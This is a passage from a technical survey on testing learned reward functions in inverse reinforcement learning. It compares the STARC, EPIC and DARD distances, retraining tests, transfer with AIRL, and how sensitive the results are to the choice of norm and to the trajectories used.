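Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC in practice requires value functions, which take a lot of computation in large environments, when the reason for comparing rewards directly was to avoid computationally heavy learning. Their own distance, SRRD, builds on EPIC instead and adds terms to cope with sparse samples. The objection is partly right, because a tester has to estimate the value function V separately for each reward, usually with a neural network. But the policy stays fixed, so the tester doesn't have to search for a good one or risk that search failing. Skalse and colleagues add that sampled transitions are enough, and that the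 tester can even compute V in a different environment built to make the calculation easy.

### What a small distance guarantees

For a distance d to be useful, a small value should mean that relying on the learned reward can't cost much. Skalse and colleagues call this soundness. Formally, d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any two policies where the learned reward rates π_2 at least as high as π_1,

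J_true(π_1) − J_true(π_2) ≤ U × (max J_true − min J_true) × d

The left side is the true return lost by switching from π_1 to π_2 when π_2 scores higher under the learned reward. The bracket is the range of true returns, so the formula bounds the loss as a fraction of that range. The bound holds for any such switch, including those between mediocre policies.

Conversely, a distance d is complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that, for any true and learned rewards, there are policies π_1 and π_2 where the learned reward rates π_2 at least as high as π_1, but switching from π_1 to π_2 lowers J_true by at least L × (max J_true − min J_true) × d. (The full definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if each rates all policies equally.) A large distance therefore means that high regret is possible. A test can accept a dangerous reward if its distance is unsound, or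 reject a harmless one if its distance is incomplete.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The main step in the soundness proof bounds the difference in returns. If two rewards differ by at most ε on every step, the returns of any policy differ by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). The learned reward can overstate the return of π_2 by that much and understate the return of π_1 by that much. If it favours π_2, switching from π_1 to π_2 therefore lowers the true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ = 0.9. The proof applies this bound to the standardised rewards and then converts the result back to the original scale.

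The completeness proof uses the fact that the set of occupancy measures is a solid shape, so a small ball fits inside it. If the two standardised rewards point in different directions, we can pick two opposite points on the ball that have the same return under the learned reward but different returns under the true reward. The gap in true return grows with the angle between the rewards, and that angle grows with the STARC distance.

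Any two sound and complete distances also agree up to constant factors. If d_1 is complete and d_2 is sound, then the worst possible share of the range lost is at least L_1 d_1 and at most U_2 d_2, so d_1 ≤ (U_2/L_1) d_2. Swapping d_1 and d_2 gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC.

The constants can be large, though, so a small distance can still allow a large loss. In the corridor, if the learned reward puts tea at −5, an agent that heads for the coffee 5 times in 14 and otherwise for the tea gets a learned return of exactly 0, the same as pacing forever. Its true return is 5.79, while pacing's is 0. Switching from this agent to pacing therefore loses 64% of the range without lowering the learned return, even though the STARC distance is only 0.13. The constant U for this distance must be at least 4.8, so a distance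 of 0.1 can't rule out losing 48% of the range.

For tea at 9.5, the worst permitted switch loses slightly less, 58%, even though the STARC distance is about four times as large. Two distances that agree up to constants can still rank learned rewards differently, and neither necessarily ranks them by worst-case regret. The guarantee is most useful when the distance is very close to zero.

### How EPIC can have a regret bound and still be unsound

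EPIC comes with a theorem that looks much like soundness. If π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards R_A and R_B, Gleave and colleagues prove that

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖ / (1 − γ) × D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)

‖R_A‖ measures the size of the reward's entries. K depends on the set of transitions used for the correlation. For every transition, K times its share of that set must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. The bound holds in environments the tester has never seen, as long as the set includes the transitions that occur there.

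The bound is also very loose. With four states, two actions, all 32 transitions counted equally and γ = 0.9, K is 32. If ‖R_A‖ is the root mean square of the corridor rewards, 5.4, the factor multiplying the distance is about 27,600. No policy in the corridor can lose more than 9, so the bound is uninformative until the distance falls below about 0.0003, which requires a correlation above about 0.9999998.

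EPIC is unsound because its bound scales with the size of the reward's entries, while soundness requires it to scale with the range of returns. Looseness alone would not make it unsound, but S'-redistribution can make the entries as large as we like without affecting any policy's return.

On the slippery floor, a step right from cell 3 reaches the coffee with probability 0.8. Suppose we add a term to the reward for that step, equal to −1,000,000 if the agent arrives and 4,000,000 if it slips. The term averages zero, so it doesn't change any policy's expected return. If we add it to both the true reward and the true reward times −1, the two resulting rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. But the term is so much larger than everything else in their canonical forms that the two forms are almost identical, and the EPIC distance is below 0.0001. Gleave's bound still holds, because it multiplies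 this distance by the enormous size of the entries, but it doesn't rule out the worst possible loss. STARC averages the term away before measuring, and gives the maximum distance.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same construction works in every environment, but it needs an unusual true reward. A tiny EPIC distance is much more reassuring for a benchmark reward with modest entries and no lottery. A tester can check for the problem by comparing the size of the true reward's entries with the range of its returns.

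EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose two rewards are zero except for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays put and 0.01 if it moves to a certain other state, and the second swaps these values. Under both, a policy's expected return is a positive multiple of how often it takes that action, or always zero if the action never leads to either state. The two rewards therefore rank policies identically in every environment, yet their EPIC distance is above zero. DARD is also incomplete, but for a different reason. In a ring of three states where every action leads to the next state, two rewards can be equal on every possible move and still have a positive DARD distance, because they differ on impossible ones. Nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

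Some of EPIC's incompleteness is unavoidable because EPIC is meant to work in all environments. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is zero for any pair of rewards. A distance can be complete only for a particular environment, and STARC has stronger guarantees because it is defined for one.

### A test on random environments

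To see whether the theory matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. In each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards. They also moved from the first reward of each pair towards the second in 16 small steps, because two random rewards are usually far apart. Comparing the first reward with the reward at each step gave 49,152 pairs.

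For each pair they computed regret in both directions: the share of the range lost by using the second reward's optimal policy under the first reward, and the reverse. They averaged the two. Then they correlated this regret with 223 different measures, made by combining six ways of canonicalising (including none) with various norms. With the L2 norm for both normalising and measuring, the results were:

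| Canonicalisation | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 |
| VAL (a STARC metric) | 0.856 |

By squared correlation, EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and STARC for about 73%. The metric in the fourth row uses the same value function as VAL but removes only shaping, and it does no better than DARD. Nearly all of STARC's advantage over the others therefore comes from removing S'-redistribution.

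This experiment may overstate STARC's advantage. It used rewards with a separate random number for every combination of state, action and next state, so they contained a great deal of the variation that only VAL averages out. Many benchmark rewards don't depend on the next state so randomly, and in a deterministic environment S'-redistribution affects only impossible transitions. The gap would probably be smaller in those settings. The experiment also measured regret only for optimal policies, although the theorems cover every pair of policies.

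Still, VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. The choice of norm also mattered. The best measure (0.876) combined the version of VAL without averaging with a norm that gives unlikely transitions little weight, and it is not a STARC metric.

### Different distances for different uses

The remaining objection concerns the whole idea of a single correct distance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that the error in a learned reward depends on what someone will do with it, and they give each use its own distance. Three of their examples are:

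- For planning, the error is the true return lost by an agent that is optimal for the learned reward. If several policies are optimal, the worst one counts.
- For scoring policies, it is the largest difference between a policy's true and predicted expected returns.
- For greedy choice, where the user always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, it is the immediate true reward lost, averaged over states.

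Applied to the corridor (with greedy choice averaged over cells 2 and 3), these give:

| Learned reward | STARC | Planning | Scoring policies | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea at −5 | 0.13 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Tea at 9.5 | 0.51 | 5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| log π of the MCE expert | 0 | 0 | 9.15 | 2 |
| True reward × 100 | 0 | 0 | 891 | 0 |

The reward that puts tea at 9.5 is the worst of the four for planning and perfect for greedy choice. The expert's log π has a STARC distance of zero, but it misjudges every policy's return by 9.15, and it tells a greedy agent in cell 2 to walk away from the tea. (Lazzati and Metelli keep all rewards within a fixed range, which rules out errors like the 891.)

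The loss from planning with the wrong reward can change when the true and learned rewards are swapped. If the true reward is the corridor reward and the learned one is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal under the learned reward, so a planner may pace forever and lose 9. If the true reward is zero everywhere, planning with the corridor reward loses nothing. EPIC and STARC give the same distance in both cases.

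How a reward will be used also affects which reward an algorithm should output. Lazzati and Metelli imagine a driver who is late and does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. This driver may always speed, or may speed only when late. Someone who wants to predict the driver's speed on an ordinary day with the smallest worst-case error should choose a reward that predicts 75 km/h, even though that reward is certainly not the driver's. Using the same data for two purposes may therefore require two different rewards.

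This does little damage to STARC when the reward is used for planning in the environment where the tester measured the distance. Planning is a special case of the soundness theorem, so a distance near zero is enough. At moderate distances, a measure made for planning is more informative. The tea at −5, for example, has a STARC distance above zero, but a planner loses nothing by using it. For uses that need more than the correct policy ordering, such as absolute scores or greedy choices, even a STARC distance of zero guarantees nothing.

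A change of environment is easier to handle because the tester can recompute the distance with the new transitions. Adding the wall to the corridor raises log π's STARC distance from 0 to 0.62. This increase correctly reflects that an agent trained on log π will push against the wall instead of fetching the tea.

Recent papers choose measures that suit their purpose. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies reward transfer to a new environment and reports the resulting policy's regret there separately from the reward's error in the original environment. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores how well a reward ranks a varied set of trajectories, partly because training policies in its environments takes a lot of compute and partly because it aims for a reward aligned with the true one, whether or not that reward is easy to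 train on.

### The need for a reference reward

All of these distances compare one reward function with another, so they measure a learned reward's error only if the reference is correct. A learned reward at distance zero from a wrong reference is also wrong. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends them for data sets that include the true rewards.

The reference reward must also be kept out of training. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains the learned reward to reduce its EPIC distance from the reference. A low EPIC distance on the training data then mainly shows that the optimisation worked, so an independent test would need different data or a different measure.

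If the true reward exists but is impractical to query often, Gleave and colleagues suggest querying it a limited number of times, fitting a proxy, and comparing all later rewards with the proxy. By the triangle inequality, if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.10 from the proxy, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. But establishing the 0.05 bound requires access to the true reward.

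## Training a new policy on the learned reward

To find out what a learned reward teaches, a tester can train an agent on it and see how the agent behaves. The retraining test has four steps:

1. Freeze the learned reward.
2. Train a new policy on it from scratch, starting from random behaviour.
3. Score that policy by the true reward.
4. Compare the score with the expert's, or with the score of a policy trained on the true reward.

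### Inverse learning error

Inverse learning error (ILE) is the true value that the new policy loses, added up over all the states it could start from. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the measure to Choi and Kim (2011) and define it as

ILE = Σ_s | V(s, π_true) − V(s, π_learned) |

where π_true and π_learned are optimal policies for the true and learned rewards, and V(s, π) is the expected true return of π from state s.

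In the corridor, the best possible values are 9 from cell 2 and 10 from cell 3. If the learned reward for tea is 9.5, the agent turns left in cell 2 and gets 4 but still walks right from cell 3, so the ILE is 5 + 0 = 5. A test that started every episode in cell 3 would show no loss. If the learned reward for tea is −5, the ILE is 0.

Arora and Doshi prefer this measure to comparing the two policies directly, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin a task, while two different policies may both be optimal. The measure is ambiguous when several policies are optimal under the learned reward. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the ILE in the corridor is 0 if the solver returns "always right" and 19 if it returns pacing.

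Snoswell and colleagues used ILE to compare algorithms on FrozenLake, a slippery grid of 16 cells. With 50 demonstrations, their own algorithm had an average ILE of 55.2, compared with 634.0 and 596.7 for two older ones. The scale depends on the environment, so only the comparison is informative. More demonstrations didn't bring the error down to zero, because even an optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes and the algorithm was also learning from the unlucky failures. When they removed the failures, the ILE fell to 0. But removing them requires knowing what counts as success, which an observer of an unfamiliar agent may not know.

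### Why the original policy can succeed where a new one fails

Many IRL algorithms train a policy while they learn the reward, and researchers often report how well that policy does. McKinney and colleagues call this policy the sampler, and call a new policy trained on the frozen reward a relearner. The sampler learns from a long series of changing rewards. An early version of the reward may teach it to stay out of a bad region. The algorithm then gets little new data from that region, so later versions of the reward can be wrong about it without affecting the sampler. A relearner starts with random behaviour, enters the region, and learns only from the final version.

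GAIL, the imitation method behind the ant that couldn't adapt to losing two legs, is an extreme case. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, and rewards the policy for steps that look like the expert's. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the policy copies the expert perfectly, the classifier can't distinguish them and outputs 0.5 for every step. The final reward is then the same everywhere. In the corridor, a new agent trained on a constant positive reward would pace forever, and one trained on a constant negative reward would take the tea from cell 2, because that ends the episode soonest.

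Less extreme methods fail too. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) gave simulated robots a main task and an extra "common-sense" reward, such as one for moving at a certain speed. IRL trained an agent that did the main task and showed the common-sense behaviour. New agents trained on the final learned reward plus the known main-task reward succeeded at the main task every time but didn't show the common-sense behaviour. The correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was only 0.18.

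*EvIL* (2024) reports that new agents trained on rewards from conventional IRL algorithms are consistently suboptimal, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. But in *f-IRL* (2020), two methods each learned a reward from a single expert trajectory, and new agents trained to convergence on those rewards came close to the expert's true return.

### More practice for the sampler, worse rewards for everyone else

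McKinney and colleagues tested how the sampler's training affects the reward, using the two-legged HalfCheetah. Its true reward combines forward speed with a cost for large actions. Their algorithm learns from preference comparisons instead of demonstrations, and repeats four steps:

1. The sampler runs and produces recordings.
2. A simulated judge compares pairs of 50-step segments.
3. A neural network fits a reward to the judgements, with the same formula as T-REX.
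4. The sampler practises on the updated reward.

The judge makes mistakes at exactly the rate the formula predicts, so misspecification can't explain the results.

The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each resulting reward, for 50 retrainings per budget. As the budget grew, the samplers earned higher true returns and the new policies earned lower ones. Judging the rewards only by the samplers' returns would therefore have favored those that worked worst for training new policies.

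McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the data. A sampler with a large budget soon runs well, so nearly all the segments shown to the judge are good ones. In their example data sets, segments from an 8-million-step run were concentrated at high true rewards, while segments from a 1-million-step run covered the range much better. The reward network may therefore overfit to good running and give poor guidance to a new policy that can barely move. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't vary the mix of segments independently of the budget.

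The effect didn't appear in a 10 × 10 gridworld with a single goal. There the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew after 400,000 steps of practice, but the relearners did no worse. McKinney and colleagues think a sampler in such a small world either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores so little that learning fails completely. In either case, a reward is unlikely to work for the sampler but not for a relearner.

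A larger gridworld did produce failures, and their cause was clearer. It has 20 × 20 cells and a wall across the middle with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying in the "inside" half. Samplers spent most of their time there, so the data contained little information about the outside half, and the network sometimes gave outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

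McKinney and colleagues then replaced the single network with the average of five, each fitted to a different resample of the data. The samplers did about as well as before, but now every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

A simplified calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the best inside cell has a learned reward of 10, and the network's predictions for 200 outside cells are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. The highest of the 200 predictions will be about 11 on average, enough to attract an agent that can stay in one cell forever. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 4/√5 ≈ 1.8 and the highest prediction to about 5. Real networks fitted to overlapping data share some of their errors, so the benefit is usually smaller.

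In the gridworlds, a program computed the best policy for each learned reward directly (allowing for a little randomness), so poor training can't explain the relearners' failures. The HalfCheetah relearners used an ordinary learning algorithm with the same settings as the sampler. Their low true returns show that training on the learned rewards with that algorithm produced bad policies, but the best policy under those rewards might still earn a high true return.

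McKinney and colleagues also warn that their true rewards were simple, that the failures in harder tasks such as Atari games may have other causes, and that neither less practice nor ensembles will necessarily help at a larger scale. Comparisons usually carry more information about a reward than demonstrations do, so the results give no reason to expect demonstration-based IRL to be safer. But the link between practice and failure may not hold for demonstration-based IRL, because the expert's data don't change as the sampler improves.

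### Retraining in a changed environment

A stricter version of the test changes the environment before retraining. In the corridor, the expert's log π fails it when used as the reward. With the wall added, the new agent misses the tea, which would return 4 from cell 2 and 3.6 from cell 3, so the ILE rises from 0 to 7.6.

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to avoid this. Like GAIL, it trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, but the classifier has a fixed form:

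D(s, a, s') = exp(f(s, a, s')) / ( exp(f(s, a, s')) + π(a | s) )

where D is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert and π is the current policy. When the policy matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, which means f = log π(a | s). So f doesn't become constant, but on its own it is just the trivial reward. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

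The h terms are potential shaping. Since log π is the true reward shaped with the expert's soft value function, h can represent the value function and g the true reward. g must depend only on the state, because if it could also depend on the action, g could equal log π and h could be zero.

Their theorem gives conditions under which this works. Suppose the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned reward produces the expert's policy. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If every pair of states is connected by a chain of links, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, whatever environment it's later used in.

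The proof is short when each action leads to only one next state. Two rewards that produce the same policy differ by γφ(s') − φ(s) for some function φ of the state. Neither reward depends on the action, so φ must have the same value at every state the agent could move to from s. Because the links connect all the states, φ is constant.

The corridor fails the condition, because nothing links the odd cells to the even ones unless the agent can stand still.

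The theorem as stated is too strong for environments with random transitions, where only the average of φ over the next states has to be the same for each action. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the next state is random and does not depend on the agent's action. If any state can follow any other, all states are linked, yet every state-only reward produces the same behaviour. Fu and colleagues claim exact recovery by AIRL itself only for deterministic environments.

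The other assumptions matter too. AIRL avoids Skalse and Abate's impossibility results for transfer only by assuming a form of reward that rules out S'-redistribution. If the true reward includes the effort of an action, g can't represent it. This may partly explain why, on HalfCheetah with no change of environment, AIRL's own policy scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with an unrestricted one. The leftover constant is harmless only when episodes can't end early, but in the corridor they can.

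Fu and colleagues ran three transfer experiments, training new policies on the learned rewards:

- In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and its policy was optimal after they changed the transitions. The unrestricted version did only slightly better than random behaviour. (Transitions here were random, but the averages of φ would have to satisfy 48 equations in 16 unknowns, which almost never happens unless φ is constant.)
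- In a small maze, they moved the wall so that the expert's route was blocked. Only agents trained on the state-only AIRL reward reached the goal consistently. The other rewards encouraged the old route.
- In the disabled-ant test, new agents averaged 130.3 on the state-only reward, while the policy copied by GAIL scored −58.8. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 315.5.

The ant result is better than imitation's, but it is only 41% of the score the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated the disabled-ant test with a different method, and its new policies almost reached the expert's score in all five trials.

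Researchers can also collect demonstrations in several environments instead of restricting the reward. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that earlier conditions for transfer, which assume full knowledge of the experts' policies, do not guarantee it when the observer has only demonstrations. They prove that two experts in sufficiently different environments are enough for transfer to any transition dynamics, and that one expert can be enough if the dynamics change only slightly. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) make this more efficient by choosing where to collect the next demonstrations. Their method first cycles through all the available environments, then picks the ones that most reduce uncertainty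 about the reward.

### Low regret with a wrong reward

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tracks errors through two stages, estimating a reward in one environment and computing a policy for it in another. The usual approach completes the first stage before starting the second, so any error in the fitted reward directly affects the new policy's values. The paper instead solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of that error.

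The test used a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 treatments, and much less data from the expert than from the new environment. A third method started from the usual solution and corrected it jointly. All three methods fix the reward's free constants by making the same assumption about giving no treatment.

| Method | Regret in the new environment | Squared error of predicted values | Squared error of the reward |
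|---|---|---|---|
| Reward first, then policy | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.6 |
| Both together | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Joint correction of the usual solution | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

Regret hardly differs between the methods, although the value errors differ by a factor of more than ten. A policy depends only on how the treatments compare in each state, so even large errors in their values can leave it almost unchanged. The value errors, shown in the second column, would matter a great deal if the goal were to predict patients' outcomes and not just choose treatments.

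The joint correction has the largest reward error and one of the two lowest regrets. But it computes its policy together with the reward, as a sampler does, so its low regret doesn't show that the frozen reward could train a new policy.

### When training goes on for longer

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a flawed human-written reward and learn a correction to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, ask a simulated judge to compare the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, and update the correction. The method mainly lowers rewards that are too high.

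To check for the failure McKinney and colleagues found, the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards with different random seeds. In the traffic, pandemic and blood glucose simulators, the new policies came close to optimal after the same number of steps as the policies trained during the repair. When training continued, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the glucose task.

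One recommendation is to retrain for the same number of steps as the repair used. This is sensible for someone who only needs a working policy, but it is too lenient as a test of the reward, because the repair process has already searched for errors that a policy can find within that many steps. A reward that produces good policies only up to a certain amount of training has not captured the goal.

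### Telling a bad reward from bad training

A failed retraining run may be the training algorithm's fault, and a successful one shows only that this algorithm found no serious flaw in the time it had. The most direct control is to score the new policy and a reference policy, such as the expert's, under both rewards:

| New policy's learned return | New policy's true return | What follows |
|---|---|---|
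| Higher than the reference's | Lower than the reference's | The learned reward ranks the two policies wrongly |
| Lower | Lower | Training missed a better policy, and the reward may or may not be wrong |
| Higher | Higher | This run found no flaw |
| Lower | Higher | The learned reward ranks the two wrongly, and training missed a better policy |

In the corridor, an agent trained on a learned reward of 9.5 for tea takes the tea. Its return is higher than that of walking to the coffee under the learned reward (9.5 against 9) but lower under the true reward (4 against 9), so the learned reward is at fault. If an agent trained on the correct reward stops exploring after finding the tea, it scores 4 against 9 under both rewards, so its training is at fault. Tien and colleagues used this comparison to attribute the failure to the reward in the feeding task and to the training in HalfCheetah.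 The returns must be averaged over enough episodes, with starting states drawn from the same distribution, or chance could reverse a comparison.

A second control trains the same algorithm on the true reward for the same number of steps. If that fails too, the task is too hard for the algorithm, and the test provides little evidence about the learned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues include this control in their scale by assigning 0 to the reference policy and 1 to a policy trained on the true reward. For the disabled ant, training on the true reward gave a score of 315.5, so neither the missing legs nor the algorithm can explain why agents trained on the learned reward stopped at 130.3.

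Even then, the learned reward might have the right optimal policy but be harder to train on. Potential shaping can greatly change training speed. *EvIL* searches for the shaping that lets a new agent learn in the fewest steps. A tester can apply such shaping to a reward that failed and train again. If the new agent succeeds, the earlier failure was due to the training.

The new policy also has to start from a random initialization, since an agent that begins with the old policy may perform well because of what it learned before. *BC-IRL* (2023) compared starting from random with keeping the old policy when transferring a learned reward to new conditions. Keeping the old policy helped slightly in the hardest case, with new starting states, and made little difference otherwise. Starting from a good policy is still useful as a separate check. If further training on the frozen reward raises the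 learned return and lowers the true one, the reward is wrong, and the drop can't be explained by the algorithm failing to find good behaviour.

Successful runs need different controls: longer training, other algorithms and more capable agents. McKinney and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues on hand-written rewards, in which larger policy networks sometimes earned more of the written reward and less of the true one, so testing with only a smaller network would have missed the flaws in those rewards.

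In a small environment, computing the optimal policy exactly removes the doubt about training. But passing the test then shows only that the learned reward's optimal policy is also optimal under the true reward in that environment. For example, with the reward that assigns −5 to tea, adding the wall to the corridor raises the ILE from 0 to 7.6.

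## How sensitive the tests are to the way they are run

A correlation or a distance depends on the learned reward, but also on how many trajectories the tester collects, which policy produces them, and how the tester calculates the result. To find out how much these choices matter, the tester can hold the learned reward fixed and change them one at a time.

### The number of trajectories

Suppose ten trajectories give a correlation of 0.9 between true and predicted returns. Another ten would give a different figure. To estimate how different, statisticians usually transform the correlation r into

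z = ½ log( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

If the returns are roughly normally distributed, z varies between samples of n trajectories with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 1.47 and the standard deviation is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.73 to 2.21, which corresponds to correlations from 0.62 to 0.98.

| Trajectories | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
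| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 to 0.91 |

Ten trajectories are too few to choose between two similar learned rewards. If one scores 0.9 and another scores 0.8 on separate sets of trajectories, each set needs about 60 trajectories before the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. Scoring both rewards on the same trajectories usually helps, because an unusual trajectory then tends to affect both scores.

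Returns are often far from normally distributed. For example, a robot that either reaches its goal or doesn't will produce two clusters of returns. Bootstrapping doesn't assume normality. The tester draws ten trajectories at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recomputes the correlation. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. The tester should resample whole trajectories rather than individual steps, because steps in the same trajectory resemble each other.

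Neither interval accounts for behaviour that is missing from the data. For example, the cleaning robot's five harmless trajectories give a correlation of exactly 1 in every resample that contains at least two different trajectories, but the robot trained on that reward still breaks vases.

### The policy that supplies the trajectories

Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They compared four learned rewards with the true one. They fitted the first directly to true reward values and the second to comparisons between trajectories, and learned the other two with AIRL. The trajectories came from a random policy, an expert, or a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step.

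The table gives EPIC distances and return distances, which are correlations between returns converted to the same scale.

| Learned reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Returns, random | Returns, expert | Returns, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.002 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.360 | 0.020 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.549 | 0.523 | 0.240 |
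| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.803 | 0.722 | 0.964 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | 0.035 | below 0.00001 | 0.166 |

For each of the four learned rewards, the largest EPIC distance is less than twice the smallest. Return distances vary much more. With random trajectories, the state-only AIRL reward is 22 times as far from the true reward as the comparison reward is, but with expert trajectories it is only 1.5 times as far. The correlation between the comparison reward's returns and the true returns is 0.999 with random trajectories and 0.74 with expert ones. Still, the four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column.

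The expert's narrow range of returns probably explains part of the drop. Suppose the predicted return equals the true return plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two is 0.995 if the true returns have a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.71 if they have a standard deviation of 1, even though the learned reward is equally accurate in both cases.

Gleave and colleagues wrote the last reward in the table, Mirage, by hand to fool the tests. It equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. Agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. The random policy rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards when the tests use the expert's trajectories. With the random policy's trajectories, the 95%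 interval for its EPIC distance is 0.003 to 0.035. More random trajectories would narrow the interval, but the result would be no less misleading.

The mixture exposes Mirage because the expert moves get the agent past the wall and the random moves then take it away from the goal. The correlation between returns is still 0.94, though, which many testers would accept. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but a mirage in a place the mixture never visits would still pass. Adding trajectories from an agent trained on the learned reward helps guard against this, since the learned reward gives that agent an incentive to go there.

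Very narrow data can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined the random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the EPIC distance of the regression reward rose to 0.705, worse than the 0.558 of the state-and-action AIRL reward.

### The same rewards with the wall moved

The researchers measured all the distances in the original maze. They then trained new agents on each reward, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved. Agents trained in the original maze run straight into the moved wall.

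| Reward used for training | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances correctly predict which learned rewards work in the changed maze, but this is a fairly easy test because the rewards fall into two widely separated groups. Within the better group, the comparison reward has the larger distance in every column of the earlier table, yet its agents did better with the wall moved. They also did better than agents trained on the true reward. This must be an effect of the training, since no policy can score higher on the true reward than the policy that is optimal for it.

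Scoring a different policy would have reversed the conclusion about AIRL. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as much as agents trained on the true reward.

The state-only result also conflicts with that of Fu and colleagues, who created this maze task and succeeded on it with state-only AIRL rewards. Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation of AIRL, and because its results varied so much, they ran it five times and kept the run with the highest true return. The score from one run of an IRL algorithm may therefore depend more on the run than on the algorithm.

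### The choice of norm

STARC uses a norm in both its normalising step and its measuring step. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value.

In the corridor, the learned reward with tea at 9.5 is further from the true reward than the one with tea at −5 under all three norms. It is 3.8 times as far with L2, 3.0 times with L∞ and 2.9 times with L1, so a pass mark chosen for one norm can't be reused with another.

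Skalse and colleagues measured how the choice of norm affects the distance's correlation with regret in their 192 random environments. With the VAL canonicalisation, using L1 instead of L2 both to normalise the rewards and to measure the distance between them raised the correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. With EPIC's canonicalisation, one change of norms cut it from 0.778 to 0.052, which makes the distance almost useless. In that case, they normalised with a weighted L∞ norm, which gives impossible transitions no weight, but measured the distance with an unweighted norm.

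The mismatch between the two steps probably explains the collapse. Each reward had 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries, and about 84% of them described transitions that were practically impossible. The first step ignored those entries, but in the second step a single one could determine the whole distance. VAL averages over the next states that can occur, so it has no separate entries for impossible ones. This fits the finding that norms mattered less for STARC distances than for the others.

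### Noise in an estimated distance

In a continuous environment, the tester has to estimate a STARC distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this for Reacher, the simulated arm, using several hand-written rewards whose approximate distances from the true reward they already knew:

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
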